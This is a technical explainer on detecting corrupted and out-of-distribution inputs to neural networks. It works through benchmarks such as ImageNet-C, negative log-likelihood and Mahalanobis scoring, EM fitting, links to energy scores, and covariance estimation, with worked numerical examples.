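# Gaussian mixture models fitted to clean features as a test for corrupted inputs

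## What does the check test, and what is it used for?

The Gaussian mixture check tests whether an input to a trained neural network is unlike the network's training data. An engineer runs uncorrupted examples from the training distribution (the clean data) through the network and records each example's features, the vector of numbers that one chosen layer outputs. The engineer then fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to these features. The GMM is a probability density that is high where clean features are common and low where they are rare or absent. It is a weighted sum of bell-shaped components, each with its own mean and covariance. A new input goes through the same network and is scored by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the fitted density at its features. If the NLL exceeds a chosen threshold, the check flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD),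 meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the clean data.

The check therefore tests whether features are atypical, not whether the network's answer is wrong. An unusual input can still be easy to classify, and the network can misclassify an ordinary one.

### Corruptions and other shifts

A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur, snow or compression, that degrades an input without changing its correct label. A photograph of a dog in fog, for example, should still be labelled "dog". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test sets that became standard. They measure average performance under damage that cameras and weather normally produce, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change that an attacker can tailor to one classifier.

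Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 corruption algorithms to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Family | Corruption types | Some everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on the lens, changing daylight |
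| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | enlarging a small image, lossy compression |

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra type per family, bringing the total to 19, and made a companion set, CIFAR-10-C, from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes). A full CIFAR-10-C evaluation, such as the one in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), therefore covers 95 corrupted test sets plus the clean one.

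Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. Fog often hides an object more than a brightness change at the same level does, so an average over types mixes easy cases with hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries a little compression, and a sensitive detector might respond to either. Changing the normalization constants would also shift the distribution, so *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* keeps the training-time constants for corrupted images.

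Corruption is one kind of covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the classes stay the same. In semantic shift, inputs come from classes the network never trained on, such as house numbers sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by whether the true label is still one of the network's classes. Covariate shift also includes changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches, which *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) separates from changes in sensing conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that a degraded satellite image counts as covariate shift only to the extent that its label remains recoverable.

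A detector's success on new classes is weak evidence that it will detect corruptions. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested a range of detectors on five kinds of shift and found that methods that excel on new classes perform inconsistently on the other kinds. *GEM-FI* (2026) notes that a mildly corrupted image may leave the network with plenty of evidence for the right class. In its experiments, corruptions generally became easier to detect as their severity rose.

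### Why fit the density to features?

Modelling the pixels directly can fail badly, although it would be simpler because it skips the network. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, then used it to score CIFAR-10 test images and images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the SVHN images as more likely than the CIFAR-10 images. Two other families of generative model gave the same result.

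*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) attributes much of the failure to the models learning from pixels that neighbouring pixels tend to match, which is true of nearly any structured image. The experiment used the same type of density model but replaced the pixels with features from EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet images. Models fitted to the features of SVHN or CelebA (celebrity faces) now separated those datasets from the other datasets almost perfectly. The model fitted to CIFAR-10 features did less well, but it still ranked a random SVHN image as less likely than a random CIFAR-10 image 73% of the time. Lower dimension alone cannot explain the improvement, because the features still have 1,792 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the images.

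This is good evidence for features, though it concerns semantic shift and a more flexible density model than a Gaussian mixture. The case for features is less clear for corruptions. A density model fitted to features can only use the information that the network passes on. Viviers and colleagues warn that encoders tend to act as low-pass filters, which smooth away fine detail, including the kind of noise that some corruptions add.

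### Confidence as a warning sign

One could try to detect corrupted inputs by flagging any input for which the classifier has low confidence. A classifier's last step is usually the softmax function, which converts one raw score per class into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 0 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do scores of 105 and 100. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that softmax ranks the classes relative to one another and gives no absolute measure of trust. An input far from the boundary between two classes can therefore get high confidence even if it is also far from every training example. Hein, Andriushchenko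 and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence to inputs very far from the data.

Corrupted images are rarely that far away, so their effect on confidence has to be measured. The usual measure is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that both accuracy and calibration worsened as corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on clean data, worked for small shifts but failed for large ones.

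Newer networks do not always become more overconfident as corruption worsens. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet-C. The older ones became more overconfident as severity increased. The newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell as corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. Recalibrating on clean data could then make calibration worse, as every recalibration method they tried did for EVA at severities 4 and 5. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of medical scanner. They found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from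 scratch. They also caution that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts.

Some newer models still give unreliable confidence scores on corrupted inputs. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained encoders on satellite images with simulated damage. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that rejected low-confidence predictions accepted nearly every prediction. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) examined three models that answer questions about images and state their confidence in words, and found that they became less accurate and less well calibrated as corruption increased. Confidence can still be useful, but its behaviour under corruption varies so much between models that it is worth adding a second signal that directly measures distance from the clean data.

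### Two uses

In deployment, the check monitors inputs by scoring each one as it arrives. A score above the threshold can trigger a fallback, such as a request for human help. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It compresses the features to 64 dimensions, fits a Gaussian mixture and scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component. This is the distance to the component's mean, scaled by the covariance to account for the spread in each direction. The time needed to score an input does not grow with the training set, as it would in a search for the nearest training example.

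Guille-Escuret and colleagues run two separate evaluations because anyone building a monitor has to decide what it should catch. In the first, the detector should flag every corrupted image. In the second, it should distinguish corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from clean images that it gets right. Flagging a harmless brightness change is therefore correct by the first standard but unwanted by the second.

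Researchers can also use the check to look for evidence that a corrupted test set they have built differs, as a whole, from the training data. This calls for a two-sample test, which assesses whether two collections of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied tests of this kind in *Failing Loudly*, but ran them on several reduced versions of the images instead of on mixture scores. They state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution.

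Such a test detects shifts more reliably with larger samples. With their best-performing method, at a 5% significance level, Rabanser and colleagues detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images and all of them from 10,000. For small shifts, the detection rate reached 54% only with 10,000 images. Shifts that affect fewer of the images are also harder to detect. When a shift affected only a tenth of them, the detection rate was 15% with 20 images and 66% with 10,000.

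The check can give a decisive result in an experiment and still be nearly useless for monitoring. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and corrupted scores follow the same curve with mean 101. With 10,000 images on each side, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.14. The observed gap will be around seven standard errors, so any sensible test will detect it. Yet a randomly chosen corrupted image will outscore a randomly chosen clean one only 53% of the time.

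A test can clearly detect a difference that is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues ran their test on MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits, and found that its official training and test sets differ, partly because the sixes slant differently. This difference did not noticeably harm the classifier.

*Robust-GCD* (2026) connects the two uses. The method measures each unlabelled image's distance from the clean images and converts it to a p-value. Clean images have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 500 out of 1,000 clean images should have p-values above 0.5. If only 400 out of 1,000 unlabelled images do, and nearly all corrupted images fall below 0.5, then about 800 of the images are clean and about 20% are corrupted. This estimate can be useful even when the labels on individual images are unreliable.

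### AUROC and FPR95

Research on monitors mostly reports two numbers. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random clean one. For example, suppose four clean images score 10, 12, 14 and 20, and four corrupted ones score 13, 18, 22 and 30. The corrupted image scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible clean-corrupted pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%. Scoring images at random would give 50% on average.

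When the AUROC is below 0.5, the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more normal than clean ones. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which revisits the pixel-density problem, the AUROC of the plain likelihood drops as low as 0.19.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean inputs, so lower is better. For example, if a threshold accepts 95 of 100 clean images and 40 of 100 corrupted ones, FPR95 is 40%.

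FPR95 stands for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which class is positive. The definition above treats clean inputs as positive. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) does the same but reports the complement, the true negative rate, so its headline 90.9% corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%. Other papers treat OOD inputs as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of clean inputs flagged when the detector's threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, a threshold low enough to catch 95 of the corrupted images might flag 70 of the clean ones, giving the same detector an FPR95 of 70% instead of 40%.

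AUROC stays the same when the positive class is swapped, as long as the direction of the score is reversed too. If only one of them is reversed, an AUROC of 81% becomes 19%. A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), can change even when both are reversed. When Lee and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the AUPR was 85.4% with clean images as positive and 94.0% with OOD images as positive.

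### Origins

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the idea of refusing to classify low-density inputs to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop. Lee and colleagues popularized the version that uses network features in 2018. They computed the mean feature vector of each class and a tied covariance matrix, meaning one shared by all classes, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as inspired by linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method.

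Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by its connection to softmax. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, then the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. Networks use softmax, so their features might be Gaussian in this way. But using softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues offered the idea only as a possibility, supported by the good accuracy of a classifier built on the distances.

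Ahuja and colleagues objected the following year. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and a plot of its final outputs showed that the two classes formed clusters with plainly different shapes. They therefore gave each class its own covariance, then fitted a Gaussian mixture to each class, with gains of up to 12 percentage points in AUROC and AUPR. By 2026 detectors of this family were standard enough that *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) included them among the baselines in a benchmark for materials science. The paper calls them "post-hoc", a common label meaning that the detector is added to a finished network without retraining it.

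The method's early success was in detecting images from other datasets and adversarial attacks, not common corruptions. The founding experiments, by Lee and colleagues and by Ahuja and colleagues, did not use CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

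## How does a fitted mixture turn an input into a score?

The check works in much the same way whether the network labels photographs or predicts traffic. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) built such a check for a network that predicts where cars and pedestrians will move next (*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*). They fitted the mixture to drives recorded in Moscow without rain or snow, then tested it on scenes that included bad weather and other cities. Most such checks follow six steps, though some skip the third.

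1. Choose the layer whose output will serve as the features. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the last layer before the class scores. Ahuja and colleagues fitted separate densities at each of three layers near the output. Wiederer and colleagues use the output of the encoder, which gives one feature vector per road user.
2. Run the clean training data through the network, with its weights frozen, and store the features. Inner layers of an image network output a large grid of numbers, so engineers often average over positions. *Act, Think or Abstain*, the robot system from the previous section, averages over all patches of an image and then over all cameras.
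3. Reduce the dimension if there are too many features for the amount of data. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which clean features vary most and keeps only the coordinates along them. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough directions to retain 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions.
4. Fit the mixture to the reduced features.
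5. Score clean examples that played no part in training the network or fitting the mixture. These scores show the normal range, from which the engineer sets a threshold. Training examples are a poor substitute because the network and the mixture have both adapted to them, so their scores tend to be too low.
6. Score the test input, using the same preprocessing, network and PCA directions as before. Nothing is refitted at this point.

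The third step can discard directions that would reveal a corruption. PCA ranks directions by how much clean features vary along them, but a corruption may push features in a direction where clean ones hardly vary. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the Mahalanobis distance gives the greatest weight to these low-variance directions. Dropping them makes the fit more stable, but the score no longer reflects changes along them.

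### The density and the score

Let z be a feature vector with d dimensions. Each of the K components has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ, and the weights are positive and sum to one. The mixture density is

q(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ),

where N is the Gaussian density. The score is

NLL(z) = −log q(z).

Wiederer and colleagues define their score exactly this way, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the negative log-likelihood as the score for density-based detectors in general.

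It helps to look at one component at a time. The logarithm of a component's weighted density is

ℓₖ = log πₖ − ½ (d log 2π + log det Cₖ + Dₖ²), with Dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

Here Dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the component's mean. The determinant det Cₖ measures how much space the component covers. A broad component spreads its probability over more space, so its density is lower even at its own mean.

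For example, a mixture in two dimensions might have two components with equal weights. The first has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(1, 1), so it is round. The second has mean (6, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so it is a flat ellipse with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The points (8, 0) and (6, 2) are both 2 units from the second mean but have very different scores.

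| | (8, 0) | (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance to the second mean | 2 | 2 |
| D₁² (first component) | 64 | 40 |
| D₂² (second component) | 1 | 16 |
| ℓ₁ | −34.53 | −22.53 |
| ℓ₂ | −3.03 | −10.53 |
| NLL | 3.03 | 10.53 |

The point (8, 0) is one standard deviation from the second mean, along the ellipse's long axis. The point (6, 2) is four standard deviations away, along the short axis. Their scores differ by 7.5, so the density at (6, 2) is about 1,800 times lower. The first component is too far away to noticeably affect either score. Both covariances have determinant 1, so the log-determinants are zero and the difference in scores comes entirely from the distances.

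A score of 3.03 means little by itself and can be compared only with other scores from the same fitted mixture. Multiplying every feature by 10 would add log 10, or about 2.3, per dimension to the score, for a total of about 147 in 64 dimensions. Scores can also be negative, because a density can exceed 1.

### Avoiding underflow

Calculating q(z) and then taking its logarithm often fails in high dimensions. If a component has unit variance in every direction, a typical clean input has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about d, so its log-density is about −1.42d, or −142 in 100 dimensions. The smallest positive number that single precision can represent is about e⁻¹⁰³ (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*). The computer therefore rounds the density to zero and returns an infinite score for an ordinary input. Double precision reaches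 down to about e⁻⁷⁴⁴, so the same problem appears at about 525 dimensions. Unusual inputs underflow in fewer dimensions than ordinary ones, and inputs with infinite scores can't be ranked against each other.

The solution is to factor out the largest term before exponentiating. If m is the largest of the ℓₖ, then

NLL(z) = −m − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ − m).

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. Any term that still underflows is negligible next to 1. For the point (6, 2), m is −10.53 and the other term is e⁻¹², or about 0.000006, which leaves the score at 10.53. Blanchard and colleagues found that this shifted formula is about as accurate as the direct one when the direct one works.

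According to the *GaussianMixture* page of the Python library scikit-learn, the method `score_samples` returns the log-likelihood of each input. The user has to flip its sign to get the NLL. The method `score` returns an average over all the inputs, so it can't be used to flag individual ones.

### Fitting without labels

The component that produced each feature vector is unknown, so expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing the memberships and refitting the components. If the memberships were known, fitting would be easy: one would take the mean and covariance of each group, as scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* guide explains.

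1. Choose starting values. A common choice is to run k-means first, which repeatedly assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.
2. In the E-step, compute the probability that component k produced point n, given the current parameters: rₙₖ = πₖ N(zₙ; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(zₙ; μⱼ, Cⱼ). The textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* calls this the component's responsibility for the point.
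3. In the M-step, refit each component, counting each point in proportion to its responsibility. With Nₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ and N points in total, lecture notes from UC Merced give the updates as πₖ = Nₖ / N, μₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ zₙ / Nₖ and Cₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ (zₙ − μₖ)(zₙ − μₖ)ᵀ / Nₖ.
4. Repeat the E-step and M-step until the likelihood stops improving. By default, scikit-learn stops when the average gain falls below 0.001, or after 100 rounds.

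For example, one round on the one-dimensional features 0, 3 and 6 might start with two equally weighted components that have means 0 and 6 and variance 1. The E-step assigns the point 0 almost entirely to the first component and the point 6 almost entirely to the second, and splits the point 3 equally between them. The first component therefore has a total count of 1.5. Its new mean is (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 1, and its new variance is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 2. By symmetry, the second component moves to mean 5 with variance 2, and the weights stay at one half. The total log-likelihood of the three points rises from −8.64 to −6.68.

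EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may stop at a local maximum. Different starting values can therefore give different mixtures, and different scores for the same input. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. *Act, Think or Abstain* uses five random starts, whereas the scikit-learn default is one.

Responsibilities make a bad anomaly score because they only measure how likely each component is relative to the others. In the two-component example, the second component's responsibility for (6, 2) is 99.9994%, even though the density there is low. Softmax confidence has the same weakness.

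### Fitting with labels

The class labels in a classifier's training data can stand in for the missing component memberships. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses one component per class. Each component's weight is the share of training examples in its class, and its mean and covariance are those of the class's features. Fitting takes a single pass over the training data and needs no starting values. The test input needs no label, because q(z) sums over all the classes.

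EM looks for parameters that give the features a high log-likelihood, log q(z), while the class-labelled fit maximises the joint likelihood of features and labels. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted three-component mixtures to synthetic data with three classes and 4% wrong labels, and found that the best parameters for the two objectives differed. Starting EM from the class-labelled fit never lowers the likelihood of the training features. But a higher likelihood on clean data does not guarantee better detection, because neither method uses corrupted inputs.

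The labelled fit also assumes that each class forms a single, roughly Gaussian cluster. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate how this assumption can fail, using points arranged around the edge of an ellipse. A single Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, where there are no points, while a mixture of ten components follows the edge. Their method uses labels to separate the classes and then runs EM within each class. When the data has no classes, as in the traffic predictor, EM on the whole dataset is the natural choice.

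The sign is easy to get wrong when implementing either method. The pseudo-code from Mukhoti and colleagues stores the log-density under the name "epistemic uncertainty" and flags values above the threshold. Code that followed this literally would flag the most ordinary inputs. Their formal algorithm correctly flags inputs with low density.

### When is the Mahalanobis distance enough?

Many detectors score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component instead of by the mixture density. The two scores may rank inputs differently, depending on the number of components and whether they share a covariance.

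With a single component, the two scores rank inputs identically, because the NLL is ½D² plus a constant. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) relies on this to detect odd sentences, using one Gaussian per layer of a language model.

With several equally weighted components and a tied covariance C, the score becomes

NLL(z) = c − log Σₖ exp(−½Dₖ²), where c = log K + ½ (d log 2π + log det C).

Let D be the distance to the nearest mean. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−½D²), and at most K times as large. It follows that

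c + ½D² − log K ≤ NLL(z) ≤ c + ½D².

So apart from the constant, the NLL differs from half the squared distance to the nearest mean by at most log K, which is 2.3 for 10 components and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference is largest when an input is equally far from every mean.

Sources disagree about whether this makes the two scores equivalent. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) derives the same bound and concludes that a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. Morteza and Li state that the nearest-class distance does not match the density, and a small example shows that they are right. In a mixture of two round components with unit variance and means (0, 0) and (2, 0), the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from both means, and the point (−0.9, 0) is at distance 0.9 from the nearest mean. By distance, (1, 0) is more unusual. But both components contribute to the density at (1,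 0), so its NLL is 2.34, lower than the 2.91 at (−0.9, 0).

The disagreement matters little when distances are much larger than log K, as they usually are in high dimensions. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) studied a related score, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the clean features. It found that the log K gap between this score and its tied-covariance mixture counterpart cannot be removed in theory, but the two corresponded closely in experiments.

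*Don't Collapse Your Features* also describes the distance as an optimal test, assuming OOD inputs are spread evenly over the relevant part of feature space. Corrupted inputs are unlikely to be spread this way. If blur pushes features in one consistent direction, a test designed for that direction could do better than any test based only on the clean density.

Unequal weights change the score by log πₖ. A component with half the data has an advantage of only 3.9 over one with 1% of it, so the weights rarely matter much in high dimensions.

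When the components have separate covariances, the log-determinants can change which of two points ranks as more unusual. Suppose one-dimensional features form two equally common clusters, a tight one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a broad one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The point 2 is two standard deviations from the tight cluster's mean, and the point 110 is one standard deviation from the broad cluster's, so 2 is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. But 2 has the lower NLL, 3.61 against 4.41, because the tight cluster's probability is concentrated in a smaller range.

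The effect grows with dimension. If one component's standard deviations are twice another's in each of 64 directions, the log-determinant term adds 64 log 2, or about 44, to its NLL. Raising the squared distance by 89 would add the same amount. Squared distances of clean inputs in 64 dimensions average about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 89 is about eight standard deviations.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend the full log-likelihood whenever covariances differ. Some implementations use only the distance anyway. *Act, Think or Abstain* calls its distance to the nearest component a GMM score, although each component has its own covariance. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* states that its detector returns the negative log-likelihood of the mixture, but the code returns the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. A comment in the code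 justifies this by stating that the omitted terms are constant for each class and the ranking is preserved. But the terms differ between classes, so the ranking can change, as it does for the points 2 and 110.

Leaving out the log-determinant may still be reasonable. In the 64-dimensional example, a corruption could raise an input's squared distance from the tight component by 80, about seven standard deviations, and its NLL would still be below that of a typical clean input from the broad component. The NLL measures how rare an input is among all clean data, while the nearest-component distance measures how unusual it is for the group it most resembles, which may be more useful when some classes vary much more than others. Published results for one score may not carry over to the other, so it matters which one an implementation computes.

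### The link to a classifier's energy score

The mixture score is also closely related to the energy score, a popular detector that needs no fitted density. The energy score uses the raw class scores that a classifier feeds into softmax, known as logits. If the logits are fₖ, the energy is

E(z) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ),

and high energy is taken as a sign that an input is OOD. Morteza and Li worked out when this agrees with the density.

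Suppose that clean features really do follow a mixture with one component per class, equal weights and a tied covariance. The class probabilities then have the softmax form that Lee and colleagues pointed out, with logits fₖ = −½Dₖ². Putting these logits into the energy formula gives −log Σₖ exp(−½Dₖ²), which is the tied-covariance NLL without its constant c. So

NLL(z) = E(z) + c,

and the two scores rank all inputs identically. Morteza and Li call the negative of this energy GEM, for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement. For unequal weights, one adds log πₖ to each logit.

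An ordinary classifier's logits need not have this form, even if its class probabilities are perfect. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−½Dₖ² = −½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μₖᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. A network's last layer can produce the other two terms with a linear function of the features, and adding the first would not reduce the loss when training on class labels. But leaving it out makes the energy too low by ½ zᵀC⁻¹z, an error that grows with the square of the distance from the origin.

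The error can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Morteza and Li plot two one-dimensional classes with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The linear logits are −2x − 2 and 2x − 2. The energy is −2 at x = 2, the mean of the second class, and −18 at x = 10, eight standard deviations beyond that mean, so by the energy score the farther point looks much more normal. The NLL rises from 1.6 at x = 2 to 33.6 at x = 10. Softmax confidence is above 99.9% at both points.

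This shows only that energy can fail. In 2021 Morteza and Li compared the scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The OOD inputs came from six other image datasets, so they tested for new content rather than corruptions. On CIFAR-100, GEM had an FPR95 of 57.0%, compared with 73.6% for energy. On CIFAR-10, GEM had the better AUROC (93.2% against 91.9%) but the worse FPR95 (37.2% against 33.0%). GEM and the nearest-class Mahalanobis distance were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on every measure, as expected from the log K bound.

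Mukhoti and colleagues made a similar comparison in the same year, using a separate covariance for each class. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the mixture density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.3% for energy from the same network. For a different type of network trained on CIFAR-100, energy did slightly better (77.8% to 76.0%). The density is the better justified score if the features are close to a Gaussian mixture, but how close they are depends on the network and on how the covariances are estimated.

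## How should the covariance matrices be estimated?

The covariance matrices describe how far clean features spread around each mean, and in which directions. Estimating them involves choosing what shapes the components may take, and correcting the estimates when there is too little data. scikit-learn offers four types of covariance and uses the most flexible one by default. The table gives the size of each type for 512 features and 10 components.

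| Type | Shape of the components | Numbers in the covariances | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | balls, each with its own radius | 10 | 5,139 |
| Diagonal | ellipsoids aligned with the feature axes | 5,120 | 10,249 |
| Tied | ellipsoids at any angle, identical for all components | 131,328 | 136,457 |
| Full | ellipsoids at any angle, different for each component | 1,313,280 | 1,318,409 |

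Each total includes 5,120 numbers for the means and 9 for the weights (the tenth follows from the others because the weights sum to one). A symmetric 512-by-512 matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. The tied model has one such matrix and the full model has ten.

Spherical and diagonal covariances take little compute but ignore correlations between features. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. If a corrupted input has one feature 1 above its mean and the other 1 below, a diagonal covariance gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, which is also the average for clean inputs. A full covariance gives 200, because the difference between the two features hardly varies in clean data.

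### When there is too little data

A covariance matrix estimated from M examples has variance in at most M − 1 directions. With M or more features, the matrix is singular, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Ahuja and colleagues point out that mixtures make the shortage of examples worse, because every component of every class needs its own matrix. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough for 512 features. ImageNet has at most 1,300 per class, and the widely used ResNet-50 network outputs 2,048 features, so a separate full covariance for each class must be singular. A tied covariance is estimated from more examples because it pools all the classes.

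An estimated covariance matrix can be invertible and still be very inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions and the estimate uses 1,000 examples. The estimated variances will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. The training examples will have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 511, but new clean examples will average about 1,050, because the estimate understates the variance in some directions and so inflates distances along them. A threshold set on the training examples would flag nearly every new clean input. With 5,000 training examples, the average for new clean examples falls to about 570.

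### Why low-variance directions dominate the score

An eigendecomposition splits a covariance matrix into perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the clean variance along direction i, and yᵢ is the input's displacement from the mean along it, then

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ.

Suppose a corruption adds independent noise with mean zero and variance s along direction i. On average, this raises yᵢ² by s and the NLL by s / (2λᵢ). If the clean variance is 0.0001 and the noise variance is 0.01, the NLL rises by 50. The same noise in a direction with clean variance 1 would add 0.005.

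For a well-estimated Gaussian with 512 features, the NLL of clean inputs has a standard deviation of 16, so an average rise of 50 from noise in a single direction is about three standard deviations. Because the noise is sometimes close to zero, a threshold that accepts 95% of clean inputs would catch only about half of the noisy ones. If the noise affected ten such directions, the average rise would be 500 and the check would catch nearly all of them.

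Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix raises the variance in this direction to 0.0101. The noise then adds only about 0.5 to the NLL, or 0.03 standard deviations. If the noise affects only this direction, the check would flag barely more noisy inputs than clean ones.

But the original sensitivity also causes false alarms. Suppose the true clean variance is 0.0004 in 100 directions, but the estimate is 0.0001 because the network fits its training examples more tightly than new ones. New clean inputs will then score on average 150 higher than expected, or more than nine standard deviations. Adding 0.01 to the diagonal reduces this excess to 1.5. Setting the threshold on held-out clean data would also prevent these false alarms, but the higher threshold would miss more corruptions.

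The addition therefore reduces the effect of harmless and harmful changes along a direction by the same factor, here about 100. It improves detection only if the harmless changes were masking the harmful ones.

### Ridge terms, shrinkage and PCA

A ridge term is a constant added to the diagonal of a covariance matrix. scikit-learn adds 0.000001 by default, which makes a singular matrix invertible but hardly affects a direction with variance 0.0001. The right size depends on the scale of the features, so a value that suits one network may be far larger than the variances of another network's features.

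Shrinkage adapts to the scale. It replaces the estimated covariance C with

(1 − α) C + α (tr C / d) I,

where tr C / d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. This moves every variance part of the way towards the average and leaves the total unchanged. If α is 0.1 and the average variance is 0.1, a variance of 0.0001 becomes about 0.0101, nearly the same as with a ridge term of 0.01.

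The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes it for recognising unfamiliar user requests with only a few labelled examples per category. *MM++* (2026) applies it to the tied covariance at each of several layers of an image network. However, a matrix with low squared error may not give the best detector, because large variances contribute most to that error, while the score depends on the inverse, where small variances matter most.

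PCA goes further by discarding low-variance directions. If the other 511 directions in the noise example have variance 1, the 99.5% rule that Ahuja and colleagues used would discard the direction with variance 0.0001, and the noise would add nothing to the score.

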